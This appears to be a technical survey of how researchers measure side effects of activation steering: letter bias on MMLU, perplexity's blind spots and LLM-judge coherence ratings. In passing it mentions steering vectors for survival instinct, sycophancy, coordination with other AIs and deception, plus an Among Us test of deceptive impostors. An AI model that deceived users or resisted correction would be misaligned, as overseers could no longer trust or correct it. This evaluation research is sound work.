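None of these experiments measured side effects on a general benchmark, so this is an inference. A steering vector that makes a model favour certain letters could raise or lower its scores on MMLU or two-option TruthfulQA without changing the model's knowledge or honesty. A new preference for A would switch some close answers to A, raising the score where A is correct and lowering it where the original answer was correct. The net effect depends on the answer key and on how many answers were close.

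Even without steering, these scores can depend on the letter and position of the correct answer. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) separated models' preference for a letter from their preference for a position. It found that the letter was a main cause of uneven choices, while the effect of position varied between models and tasks. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. On those with at least three options, moving every correct answer from the least favourable letter to the most favourable changed accuracy by 16.7 points on average.

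Adding an artificial letter preference to the models' stored MMLU scores widened the accuracy gap between letters, even though the models themselves did not change. A conservative statistical test detected no letter preference in three recent OpenAI models, and for two of them, reordering the options changed answers about as often as asking the same question twice. But researchers mostly steer open-weight models, and steering could introduce a letter preference.

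Yang and colleagues measure side effects partly by accuracy on MMLU and two-option TruthfulQA. If steering made a model favor one answer letter, the resulting change in accuracy would look like a change in knowledge on MMLU or in truthfulness on TruthfulQA.

### A check that would detect it

An evaluator can test whether steering changes the model's preference for certain letters by asking each question once for every rotation of its options, so that every option appears once under every letter. The vector, layer and coefficient need to stay fixed, and the unsteered model needs to answer the same rotated questions. With four options, reversing the order is not enough, because it only swaps A with D and B with C and would miss a preference for A and D over B and C.

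Suppose two steered models each score 70% on 100 four-option questions. The first answers 60 correctly however the options are lettered, and picks A on the other 40 regardless of which answer is listed there. The second has lost knowledge and picks the same wrong answer on 30 questions, whichever letter it is given.

| | Prefers A on 40 questions | Wrong about 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all rotations | 70% | 70% |
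| Accuracy when A is correct | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy when B, C or D is correct | 60% | 70% |
| Questions whose chosen option changes | 40% | 0% |

An ordinary MMLU run, with correct answers spread evenly over the letters, could not distinguish the two. The last row is what Ok and colleagues call the flip rate. They pair it with the positional skew, which measures how unevenly the answers to those changing questions fall across the letters. With full rotations, the two multiply exactly to the overall unevenness of the model's choices:

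spread of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew

where "spread" means the standard deviation. A rise in skew after steering points to a letter preference. A rise in the flip rate alone is harder to interpret, because models also change their answers when they are unsure, and steering might have made them unsure by damaging what they know.

The evaluator can estimate the steered model's average preference for each letter on a small set of questions, remove it from the scores on the rest, and see whether accuracy recovers. If it does, the letter preference caused at least part of the loss. The evaluator can also check this by asking for the full text of the answer or by replacing A/B/C/D with other symbols.

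No steering study appears to have published this check for a side-effect benchmark. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reruns a lettered test of a sycophancy vector with the options reversed, to separate sycophancy from a habit of answering "Agree", but this tests the vector's intended effect. The nearest case is *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), which edited activations to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in two small Gemma models and used unrelated MMLU questions to look for side effects. It kept only questions that the unedited model answered correctly under all 24 orders of the options.

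That filter makes it likely that the model knew the answers, but it also removes the questions where the model's choice was close, whose answers a letter preference would change first. The analysis of reordering after the edit covered the biology questions but not MMLU. In one example, the edited model got a biology question wrong under 19 of the 24 answer orders and right under the other five.

Farrell and colleagues compared their edits with a fine-tuning method that lowered biology scores while barely changing MMLU scores. The fine-tuned model answered "A" on 62% of questions, up from 25% before fine-tuning, so some of the drop in biology scores may have come from a bias toward "A" rather than lost knowledge.

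## Does a stable benchmark score mean that capabilities are intact?

Researchers who publish a steering method often check that the steered model still answers exam questions about as well as before. A large drop in the score is a clear warning, but a small one is harder to interpret because a steered model's written replies can become much worse while its exam score stays about the same.

### The original check

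Panickssery and colleagues ran this check when they introduced CAA. They drew ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and gave each question two options, A and B, one of them correct. They then added each of seven steering vectors at layer 14 of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and recorded the average probability of the correct letter, which was 0.63 without steering.

| Steering vector | Coefficient −1 | Coefficient 1 |
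|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Corrigibility | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Hallucination | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Short-sightedness | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Survival instinct | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Refusal | 0.64 | 0.59 |

They concluded that steering does not significantly affect MMLU performance, but gave no confidence intervals for these scores. The drops are also larger than they look, because a model that split its probability evenly between the two letters would score 0.50, only 0.13 below the unsteered model. Steering against hallucination removed 0.06, almost half of that margin. The settings a developer would be most likely to choose for safety (less hallucination, less sycophancy, more refusal) all have scores among the five lowest in the table.

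The average probability of the correct letter can also fall while accuracy stays the same. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7 on every question, the model still gets every question right.

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, used a more realistic test, in which the model has to write. The test, MT-Bench, has 80 multi-turn questions on subjects such as coding, mathematics and role play, and GPT-4 rates the replies on a ten-point scale. The researchers steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model toward harmlessness and found that vectors strong enough to improve safety could lower its score by about one point. They compare this loss to halving the computation used for the model's initial training.

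Stickland and colleagues then retrained the model to minimize how much steering changed its replies to ordinary requests. With their best method, the MT-Bench score fell by only 1.5%, and 44% fewer jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) succeeded. The larger losses before retraining don't prove that MT-Bench is more sensitive than MMLU, because Stickland and colleagues also steered more heavily. They added vectors at 21 layers and at every token, whereas Panickssery and colleagues added them at one layer and only at tokens after the user's prompt. To compare the tests' sensitivity, researchers would need to run both on the same steered model.

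### Stable scores, broken text

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist who expects every effort to fail. They built the steering vectors much as in CAA, but from answers that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote under two kinds of system prompt, one asking for the persona and one neutral. They added each vector to every token of the reply at one layer, using positive and negative coefficients of increasing size. An LLM judge rated the replies for coherence from 0 to 100.

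Coherence fell whether steering strengthened or weakened the persona, but it fell earlier and more steeply when steering strengthened it. In one example, a system prompt tells Qwen to be funny, steering with the humour vector strengthens that persona, and a user asks how to recycle household items.

| Steering coefficient | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of the reply | 78.3 | 45.6 | 10.7 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

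At a coefficient of 1, the reply is still a numbered list about recycling, with jokes that don't quite make sense. At 2.5, it is mostly the word "like". Other personas degraded more slowly. For example, a "loser" reply about a missed deadline still scored 37.1 at 2.5.

The usual tests missed much of this. In both models, MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of the unsteered score for every persona except hallucination, even at coefficients where the text was already incoherent. Hallucination may be an exception because a vector that encourages a model to invent facts could also change its factual answers, but Izawa and colleagues did not test this.

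Perplexity was not a reliable substitute for measuring coherence. In Qwen, perplexity rose about as much when steering weakened the persona as when it strengthened it, although coherence fell faster when the persona was strengthened. In Llama, perplexity roughly followed the collapse in coherence.

They also ran IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required format. Scores fell modestly, and only at larger coefficients than those that made replies incoherent. This may be because a rambling reply can still be long enough and in the right format.

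This comparison relies on the judge's coherence ratings. Three human readers agreed with the judge on about 92% of the pairs they compared, but every pair included one reply that scored above 80 and one that scored between 10 and 30. This agreement is good enough evidence that the ratings can detect a collapse as large as the one in the recycling example. It is weaker evidence that they can detect small losses of coherence, which a developer would also be most likely to miss when reading a few replies.

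### Why a letter can survive when a paragraph doesn't

The likely reason is the length of the answer, although Izawa and colleagues did not test this explanation. They steered only the tokens of the reply, so the model processed each exam question without steering. If it then answers with a letter, steering affects only one token or very few, and a correct answer changes only if another letter's logit rises above the correct letter's. In a long reply, the model generates every token under steering with its earlier tokens as context, so one odd word makes further odd words more likely.

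A simple calculation shows how much length matters. Suppose that steering adds a 0.5% chance, at each token, of a mistake that ruins the rest of the reply. A one-token answer survives 99.5% of the time. A reply of 300 tokens survives with probability

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

so 78% of long replies fail. The real process is less tidy, since models can recover from some mistakes and the risk probably rises as the text gets stranger. But even a constant risk too small to notice on MMLU would be enough to ruin most long replies.

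A researcher could test this explanation by running MMLU twice with the same vector and coefficient, asking for only the answer letter in one run and for written reasoning before it in the other. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) ran the second version. They asked Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to reason step by step before answering 171 MMLU questions, three per subject. They steered the models toward 14 styles, such as humorous, concise or empathetic, using Auto Steer rather than CAA. Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire, turns a written description of a behaviour into changes to selected features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into components that people can interpret.

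| | 8B, unsteered | 8B, steered | 70B, unsteered | 70B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 64.1% | 46.3% | 85.5% | 73.4% |
| Coherence (out of 5) | 4.57 | 2.24 | 4.95 | 3.89 |

Accuracy fell by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. The paper's abstract gives slightly larger drops because it compares steering with a prompt that asks for the same style. The loss depended heavily on the style. In the 8B model, accuracy was 61% when steering made the replies concise, 32% when it made them humorous, and 25% when it made them "educational".

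Some of the lost accuracy does not reflect lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it did not mark its final answer in the required way, and they found that such replies were often incoherent. An unfinished answer is no more useful to a user than a wrong one, but counting the two separately would show how often the model reached a wrong conclusion.

Replies with the lowest coherence rating were correct 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for those with the highest. This would fit with broken text leading to wrong answers, but the correlation across individual replies was only about 0.3, and difficult questions could cause both confused reasoning and wrong answers. Sprejer and colleagues also did not run the letter-only version, so Auto Steer might have lowered letter-only scores just as much.

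### Protected benchmarks and unprotected arithmetic

Raj found a similar gap with CAA vectors. He limited losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a short description). All three are multiple-choice, so the model never has to write an answer. He then tested the settings chosen under the three-point limit on two other tasks.

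The first was GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that the model solves in writing. Across 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points, more than three times the loss he allowed on the protected benchmarks. The second was WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where perplexity rose by an average of 6.63%.

Both kinds of damage tended to increase with the size of the added vector relative to the model's normal activations. The rank correlation was 0.82 for the loss on WikiText-2 and 0.57 for the loss on GSM8K. If the losses were only noise, we would not expect them to grow with the strength of the steering.

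GSM8K differs from the three protected multiple-choice benchmarks in both subject and format, so the result doesn't show whether steering damaged arithmetic or the ability to write out the working. But limiting losses on those benchmarks didn't limit them on GSM8K.

An important limitation of the GSM8K result is that Raj used only 64 questions, the same ones each time. Only 14 of the 56 combinations had a confidence interval entirely below zero, and the other 42 intervals included zero.

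### What a non-significant drop shows

A 64-question test can easily miss a large loss, so we can't conclude that those 42 combinations left arithmetic intact.

The steered and unsteered models answer the same questions, so the uncertainty depends on how many answers change. Let b be the share of questions that go from right to wrong under steering, c the share that go from wrong to right, and n the number of questions. Then

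drop in accuracy = b − c

standard error = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

and an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the drop.

Suppose that, on a 64-question test, steering makes 10 correct answers wrong and 4 wrong answers correct. The score falls by 6 questions, or 9.4 percentage points, which is close to the average drop that Raj measured. The table compares this result with the same proportions on 1,500 questions, the number Raj used from each of MMLU and HellaSwag when choosing coefficients. The last row assumes that steering still changes 22% of the results, counting changes in both directions.

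| | 64 questions | 1,500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Measured drop | 9.4 points | 9.4 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the drop | −1.9 to 20.6 points | 7.1 to 11.7 points |
| True drop that the test would detect 80% of the time | about 16 points | about 3.4 points |

The drop is not statistically significant on 64 questions, where the data are compatible with both no damage and a 20-point loss. A drop of the same size is clearly significant on 1,500 questions.

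The 56 combinations are more informative together than any one is alone. If steering never affected GSM8K scores, about 2.5% of the intervals, or one or two of the 56, would lie entirely below zero by chance, but Raj found 14. The combinations are not independent tests, though, because they share the same 64 questions and the same four models. If those questions happen to be unusually sensitive to steering, every combination will overstate the damage.

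The average is also a poor guide to the damage at a typical setting. An average loss of 10.24 points could mean moderate damage in almost every combination, or it could mean that 14 combinations lost about 41 points each and the rest lost nothing. A developer choosing a single setting would need to test that setting on more questions.

To support a claim that an ability is intact, an evaluator should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, then show that the whole confidence interval for the loss stays within that limit. An evaluator who tests too few questions gets a wide interval and fails the check rather than passing by default. Raj applies this rule to his three protected benchmarks.

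The rule can also reject harmless settings. Suppose steering changes the result on 4% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The interval then extends about one point on each side, so a setting that does no net damage would fail a one-point limit about half the time. Raj acknowledges that failures under his strictest limit may partly reflect this kind of uncertainty.

A benchmark score can stay the same even when steering changes many answers. If steering turns 11% of the answers from right to wrong and another 11% from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged although 22% of the results differ. Reporting b and c separately would reveal this without further testing.

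More questions would make Raj's GSM8K result more precise, but they wouldn't have helped MMLU detect the collapse that Izawa and colleagues saw. A steered model can still pick the right answer letters when the text it writes is broken. Detecting broken text requires a task in which the model writes.

### When the exam score does fall

Although MMLU is sometimes the last benchmark to show an effect, it was the most sensitive of three in Herbster and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.3-70B. For both honesty and compassion, they tested a fixed vector and two methods that steer only some tokens.

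| Method | MMLU change, honesty | MMLU change, compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | −13 | −7 |
| Steer to target | −16 | −4 |
| Steer to mirror | −3 | 0 |

Both selective methods use the boundary that the classifier draws between honest and dishonest activations. Let ρ be the position of a token's activation along the honesty direction, and m the position of the boundary. If ρ is at or above m, the methods leave the token alone. If it is below, they move it toward honesty by different amounts:

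steer to target: shift = s − ρ

steer to mirror: shift = 2α(m − ρ)

The target s is the same for every token and, at the chosen setting, lies 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest reply. The first method therefore pushes a token just below the boundary very far, while the second barely moves it.

This difference matters because, in Llama, tokens from neutral prompts, including exam questions, fall around or below the honesty boundary. The target method treats them as dishonest and moves them all the way to s, even though they don't need correcting. Herbster and colleagues attribute the 16-point loss to this. The same method largely preserved MMLU scores when they steered Llama toward compassion, and it preserved capabilities when they steered Qwen3.6-27B toward honesty. The damage depends on the combination of vector, method and model, so a good score for one combination is weak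 evidence about another.

MMLU uses lettered answers, so a new bias toward certain letters could explain part of the loss. It can't easily explain all of the damage, because the target method with the honesty vector also lowered scores on MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the steered model's written replies with the unsteered model's.

These results are almost the reverse of Izawa and colleagues'. With the honesty vector, the fixed and target methods lowered MMLU scores sharply, while the coherence of replies in the honesty scenarios fell by only 5 and 7 points. One possible reason is that Herbster and colleagues steered the prompt as well as the reply, so the vector could interfere while the model was processing the MMLU question. That would fit the explanation based on the number of steered tokens. But the two studies also used different models, vectors and steering strengths,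 and Herbster and colleagues measured coherence and MMLU accuracy on different prompts.

A capability score can also affect how researchers interpret a success. Herbster and colleagues tested their honesty vector in a version of Among Us, a game in which a few "impostors" win by deceiving the other players. When they steered only the impostors, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. They attribute the change to honesty rather than poorer play because, they say, neither method measurably reduces capability. That argument is reasonable for the mirror method, which lost only 3 points on MMLU, but much weaker for the target method. There, the same vector lowered the same model's score by 16 points, so some of the extra defeats may have come from impostors playing worse.

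## Can perplexity detect damage to steered text?

Exam scores can miss broken text because the model writes so little in an exam. Perplexity scores running text, and it needs only one pass through a model and no human readers or LLM judge. It catches some kinds of damage, but a reply that repeats one phrase endlessly can get a better perplexity than a good reply. Researchers also use "perplexity" for three different measurements, and a result from one does not carry over to the others.

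### One formula, three measurements

For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the scoring model gives to token xₜ after reading the tokens before it. This equals one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 5 means that the tokens had a typical probability of one in five, and the lowest possible value is 1.

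The formula leaves open which model supplies the probabilities and who wrote the text.

| Scoring model | Text | What the score tells the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Steered model | Fixed text by human writers | Whether the steered model still predicts ordinary writing |
| Unsteered model | The steered model's replies | How unusual the replies are for the original model |
| Outside model | The steered model's replies | How predictable the replies are to a model that did not write them |

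None of the three directly measures whether a reply makes sense.

### The test on unrelated text

Work on activation addition, a forerunner of CAA, introduced the first measurement to the steering literature. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a "weddings" vector for GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, by subtracting the model's activations on a blank space from its activations on the word "weddings". They added the vector at layer 16, at only the first few token positions.

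They sampled 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, half of which contained at least one of nine wedding words, such as "bride", "married" and "honeymoon". They split the documents into sentences, scored each sentence with and without the vector, and divided the steered perplexity by the unsteered one. A chart in *gpt2 steering paper announcement* shows that this ratio fell from 1 in documents without wedding words to 0.96 in those where such words made up 3% of the text.

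Turner and colleagues also compared the vector with simply putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence:

| | Steering vector | Word in front |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity ratio, wedding sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Perplexity ratio, unrelated sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The extra word raised perplexity on unrelated sentences by 13%, so the test can detect a disturbance, and it detected none from the vector. A breakdown by token is consistent with this result. On average, the vector made "bride" about five times as likely, while the token with the largest drop lost about 30% of its probability. The tokens that lost the most had no obvious theme.

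This is good evidence that the vector did not affect GPT-2-XL's predictions of unrelated web text. It is much weaker evidence about the text the model generates, for two reasons.

One caveat is specific to the steering method. The researchers left out predictions at the positions where they had added the vector. They also report that adding a vector at the last position of a prompt reliably broke the syntax of the text that followed. CAA steers every token after the prompt, so an evaluator of CAA has no unsteered positions there to measure.

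The other reason applies to any fixed text. At each step the scoring model reads the human author's words, regardless of what it would have written itself, so its mistakes never enter the context. In the earlier calculation, steering adds a 0.5% chance of a ruinous mistake at each token. On fixed text, that removes 0.5% of the probability from the author's tokens and multiplies perplexity by 1/0.995, which raises a perplexity of 20 to 20.1. Few evaluators would worry about that increase, but 78% of the same model's replies would fail if it wrote 300 tokens of its own.

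In a separate experiment, Turner and colleagues also scored generated text. They steered OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment, and scored the continuations with an outside model, OpenAI's davinci-002. Perplexity rose from 9.0 to 24.2 when they steered positive reviews toward negative continuations, and from 9.4 to 21.0 in the other direction. These results don't conflict with the wedding test, which used a different model and vector. As the researchers point out, some of the rise is the intended effect, since a cheerful ending to a scathing review is improbable however well the model writes it.

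### How a broken reply gets the better score

Scoring the model's own replies includes its mistakes in the measurement, but repetitive text can then get a lower (better) perplexity than fluent text. Suppose a steered model gets stuck on one phrase. After a few repetitions the next word is easy to guess, and each token has a probability of 0.9, so the perplexity of the repeated tokens is about 1.1. A fluent reply to the same question is less predictable. Its tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.2, which gives a perplexity of 5.

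looping reply: 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1

fluent reply: 1 / 0.2 = 5

An evaluator who treats low perplexity as a sign of quality would prefer the loop, even if the reply began strangely. If the reply starts with ten tokens of probability 0.05 each before it loops, its perplexity is about 1.5 after 100 tokens and 1.2 after 400, so the score improves as the loop continues.

Averaging perplexity across replies can hide damage that is visible in the individual scores. Suppose half of the replies are loops with a perplexity of 1.1, and the other half are equally long jumbles of words with a perplexity of 22.5. Every reply is useless, but their combined perplexity is about 5, the same as for the fluent reply.

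This happens in real steered models. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, Pletenev (2026) steered two small models toward formal language as part of testing whether steering could leave a hidden mark in a text. The table shows the perplexity of the steered replies divided by that of the unsteered replies, both measured under the unsteered model. Strength is the added vector's length as a fraction of the activation's length.

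| Steering strength | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.73 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.15 | too broken to score |

In Llama, perplexity rises with steering strength, as a measure of damage should. In Qwen, it first falls by 28%, which Pletenev attributes to more generic phrasing. At a strength of 0.6, Qwen's perplexity is only 15% above normal, even though one reply in ten has collapsed into repetition, such as "singular and singularly singular".

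Scoring the text with an outside model doesn't solve this. When Pletenev had Llama-3.1-8B score the same Qwen replies, the ratio was 1.13 instead of 1.15. A loop is predictable to almost any language model. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) also reports surprisingly low perplexity for looping text from unsteered models.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that, under strong steering, Gemma-3 models repeated words such as "contentment" and had low perplexity, while Llama-3.2 became incoherent and reached a perplexity of 1,870. Gemma-2-2B's perplexity also fell under stronger steering, and the paper suggests that steering may have made its text more coherent. That may be true, but it can't be established without reading the text, because Gemma-3's repetitive text also had low perplexity.

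### Fluent text with a high perplexity

Good writing can also have high perplexity. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) compares models that rewrite AI-generated text in a more human style. Under GPT-2, the human reference text has a perplexity of 23.7, while Mistral-7B's rewrites have a perplexity of 9.0. The paper interprets the lower figure as a sign that the rewrites are smoother than human prose.

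A rise in perplexity is stronger evidence of damage when other measures also worsen. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, steered four models with random vectors to give each a recognisable signature. They argue that perplexity in this setting mainly shows how far the text has shifted from the base model's usual output. For example, Ministral-3-8B's perplexity on everyday questions rose from 8.1 to 18.0, but they found no disruption of meaning when they read the replies.

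Their other results suggest that something did go wrong, so perplexity may have detected real damage that was hard to see by reading. Ministral's score on those questions from a classifier trained to grade text quality fell from 0.55 to 0.48, the largest drop among the four models. Ministral also lost more than four points on MMLU, while no Llama model lost as much as one.

### How well perplexity tracks judged fluency

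These cases show that perplexity can fail in either direction, but not how often. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) measured how often it fails, using four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. They tried to make each version write about each of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, using prompts, fine-tuning or one of three steering methods, including CAA. Counting the unmodified models, this gives 48 combinations of model and method.

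For each combination and concept, the researchers generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens. An outside model, OLMo2-13B, supplied the perplexities. An LLM judge, which agreed reasonably well with human raters, scored fluency from 0 to 2. The researchers averaged each measure within each combination, then calculated rank correlations across the 48 averages:

| Measure | Rank correlation with judged fluency |
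|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 |
| Share of distinct words | 0.81 |

If lower perplexity reliably meant greater fluency, the first figure would be strongly negative. Knowing which of two combinations had the lower perplexity therefore did not help predict which one the judge would find more fluent.

Individual examples help explain the zero. "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated several times, had a perplexity of 4.3, lower than the 5.2 of a plain, correct description of carrots as a source of vitamin A. The question "What is the sound of the carrot?" is grammatical but short and unusual, and it scored 50.3. Steering often produced repetition, which lowers perplexity, while fine-tuning tended to produce short, inventive sentences, which raise it.

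Given this mixture, the correlation is strong evidence against using perplexity to compare steering with prompting or fine-tuning, because those methods change the style of the text in different ways. It does not show that perplexity is useless for following a single vector as its coefficient increases. In Pletenev's tests, using perplexity this way worked for formality in Llama but not in Qwen, and an evaluator would not know in advance which kind of model they had. Izawa and colleagues found a similar split between the two model families with persona vectors.

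### Counting repeated words

The measure that did well is the share of distinct words, which linguists call the type-token ratio. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. One steered model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Four copies of that sentence contain 40 words but only 6 different ones, a ratio of 0.15.

The correlation of 0.81 probably overstates how well this ratio measures fluency in general. The judge's instructions listed repetition as a reason to give the lowest rating, so a count of repeated words was bound to agree with its ratings to some extent. Steering in these experiments also tended to fail by making the model repeat the target concept, which is the kind of failure the ratio detects. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough for future methods that cause subtler damage.

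The ratio would miss some kinds of damage. Shuffling the words of a good reply leaves it unchanged, and a random list of dictionary words scores close to 1. The ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, even in good prose, because words like "the" recur. Evaluators should therefore compare texts of similar length. The 100-token limit partly ensured this, and the researchers found little relative change in their measures at 300 tokens.

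Counting longer sequences avoids part of the problem, since ordinary prose rarely repeats the same four words. Pletenev discards any steering setting at which more than 5% of replies are either empty or made up of four-word sequences of which fewer than half are distinct. The carrot loop would fail, with only 9 distinct sequences out of 37. The rule excluded the Qwen setting that had looked acceptable by perplexity. Because it counts failed replies instead of averaging a score, loops and jumbled text can't cancel out.

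Since repetition lowers perplexity and jumbled text raises it, another option is to combine the two measures. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026), which is about written explanations of models' predictions rather than steering, proposes

fluency-diversity rate = D² / ln(perplexity)

where D is the share of distinct two-word sequences and a higher rate is better. Suppose that D is 0.1 in the invented loop and 0.95 in the fluent reply. The loop then scores 0.09 and the fluent reply 0.56, which is the right order. But the formula fails for a tighter loop. If each of its tokens has a probability of 0.999, the logarithm is close to zero and the loop scores about 10. Separate limits on perplexity and repetition are safer than one combined score.

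### What perplexity is still good for

A steered model can't lower its perplexity on fixed text by writing something repetitive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used this measure to compare two sets of vectors for suppressing deception, one taken from activations at the last token of the prompt and the other from activations over the reply. The table shows the model's perplexity on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-2 when steered with vectors for suppressing fabrication that a prompt had instructed.

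| Steering coefficient | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector from the last prompt token | 5.2 | 7.3 | 13.9 |
| Vector from the reply | 8.0 | 48.2 | 276 |

Random vectors left perplexity near its normal level. The vectors from the reply did far more damage and steered less effectively, both good reasons to prefer the other set. An evaluator can run this test in minutes, without generating any replies. The test also avoids much of the difficulty with intended effects, because a model has little occasion to deceive when the text is an encyclopedia article.

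A large increase in perplexity on fixed text is therefore a good reason to reject a setting, but a setting that causes only a small increase still needs tests in which the model writes. Perplexity can also help narrow the range of steering strengths to try. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which steers models to reason about an argument's logic regardless of its content, perplexity changed little at the most effective strengths, around 0.4 to 0.6, and rose markedly only from 0.8. This identifies strengths to avoid, but replies at the remaining strengths still need checking.

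### What a reported perplexity needs to specify

Recent papers still use perplexity as evidence that steering has preserved fluency. *VISPA* (2026), a method for steering models toward different human values, reports a perplexity of 13.98 without steering and 16.05 with it, an increase of 15% that it describes as minimal degradation. In Pletenev's experiment with Qwen, perplexity rose by the same proportion when one reply in ten collapsed. VISPA may well have caused no such collapse, but the rates of repetition and gibberish, which the paper also reports, would be better evidence than perplexity.

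*CircuitSteer* (2026) accepts only settings whose normalised perplexity lies between 0.01 and 1.5. It includes the lower limit on the grounds that values near zero indicate repetitive or collapsed text. A lower limit is a sound idea, but 0.01 seems far too low. If a value of 1 means no change from the unsteered model, as the paper's results suggest, the invented loop would score 1.1 / 5 = 0.22 and pass. Since perplexity can't fall below 1, the limit could exclude a setting only if the unsteered text had a perplexity above 100.

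A reader can interpret a perplexity only if the paper states which model did the scoring, whether that model was steered, and who wrote the text. For generated text, the sampling settings also matter. Turner and colleagues compared their film-review results with a rival method that changed sentiment more often but had a perplexity of 68.4, against 24.2 for their own. They sampled only from the most probable tokens, those making up the top 30% of the probability at each step, and penalised repeated words. The rival's figures came from text sampled without either restriction and scored by an older model. Restricting a model to its most probable tokens tends to make its text more predictable with or without steering, so part of the gap may not reflect a difference in fluency.

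Whether the scoring model sees the prompt can matter even more. Ardoin and colleagues tested whether perplexity could distinguish Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of news articles from journalists' summaries. When the scoring model also read the prompt with the article, Llama's summary had the lower perplexity in 99% of comparisons. When it read the same summaries without the prompt, this fell to 48%, no better than guessing.

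For steering toward honesty, the choice of prompt also determines whether the intended change counts as damage. If the system prompt tells the model to deceive, an honest reply is improbable because it disobeys the prompt. Herbster and colleagues avoid this by having the unsteered model score each steered reply as if the system prompt had asked for honesty. They compare this score with the one the unsteered model gives its own reply to the honest prompt, so both scores are for honest replies. They report the average negative log-probability, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and also track reply length. An honest reply that repeats itself could still score well, so this method also needs a separate count of repetitions.

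## How far can an LLM judge's coherence score be trusted?

Perplexity and counts of repeated words don't show whether a reply makes sense. People could read the replies, but a study of steering often produces thousands of them, so researchers usually have an LLM judge rate them. The judge is good at identifying incoherent text, but its ratings are much less reliable for the smaller losses in coherence that a developer would have to weigh against a gain in honesty or harmlessness. The rubrics also don't all measure the same thing.

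### What the judge looks for

Izawa and colleagues took their coherence score, which detected the collapse that MMLU did not, from *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025). They describe a judge that gives each reply a single score from 0 to 100 for being clear, free of hallucinations and free of confusion.

The other common rubric comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model bring each of 500 concepts, such as rental services, into its replies to unrelated requests. The judge separately rates how well the reply includes the concept, how closely it relates to the user's instruction, and how fluent it is, each as 0, 1 or 2. Wu and colleagues first tried a single prompt for all three, but the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the reply followed the instruction. They also have the judge write a short explanation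 before each rating, which worked much better than asking for the number alone.

| | *Persona Vectors* coherence | AxBench fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0–100 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Faults that lower the score | unclear writing, confusion, hallucinations | unnatural phrasing, awkward transitions, grammatical errors, repetition |
| What the judge should disregard | not specified | completeness, relevance, informativeness, coherence with any wider context |

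The difference matters most for steering toward honesty. Suppose an honesty vector stops a model from inventing references and leaves its prose otherwise unchanged. The *Persona Vectors* score could rise because the replies contain fewer hallucinations, while the AxBench fluency rating should stay the same. If the vector also made explanations harder to follow, the two changes could cancel out in the *Persona Vectors* score, and an evaluator would report no loss of coherence. The opposite problem arises with hallucination, one of Izawa and colleagues' six personas. Steering toward it is meant to produce false claims, so part of any fall in coherence is the intended effect.

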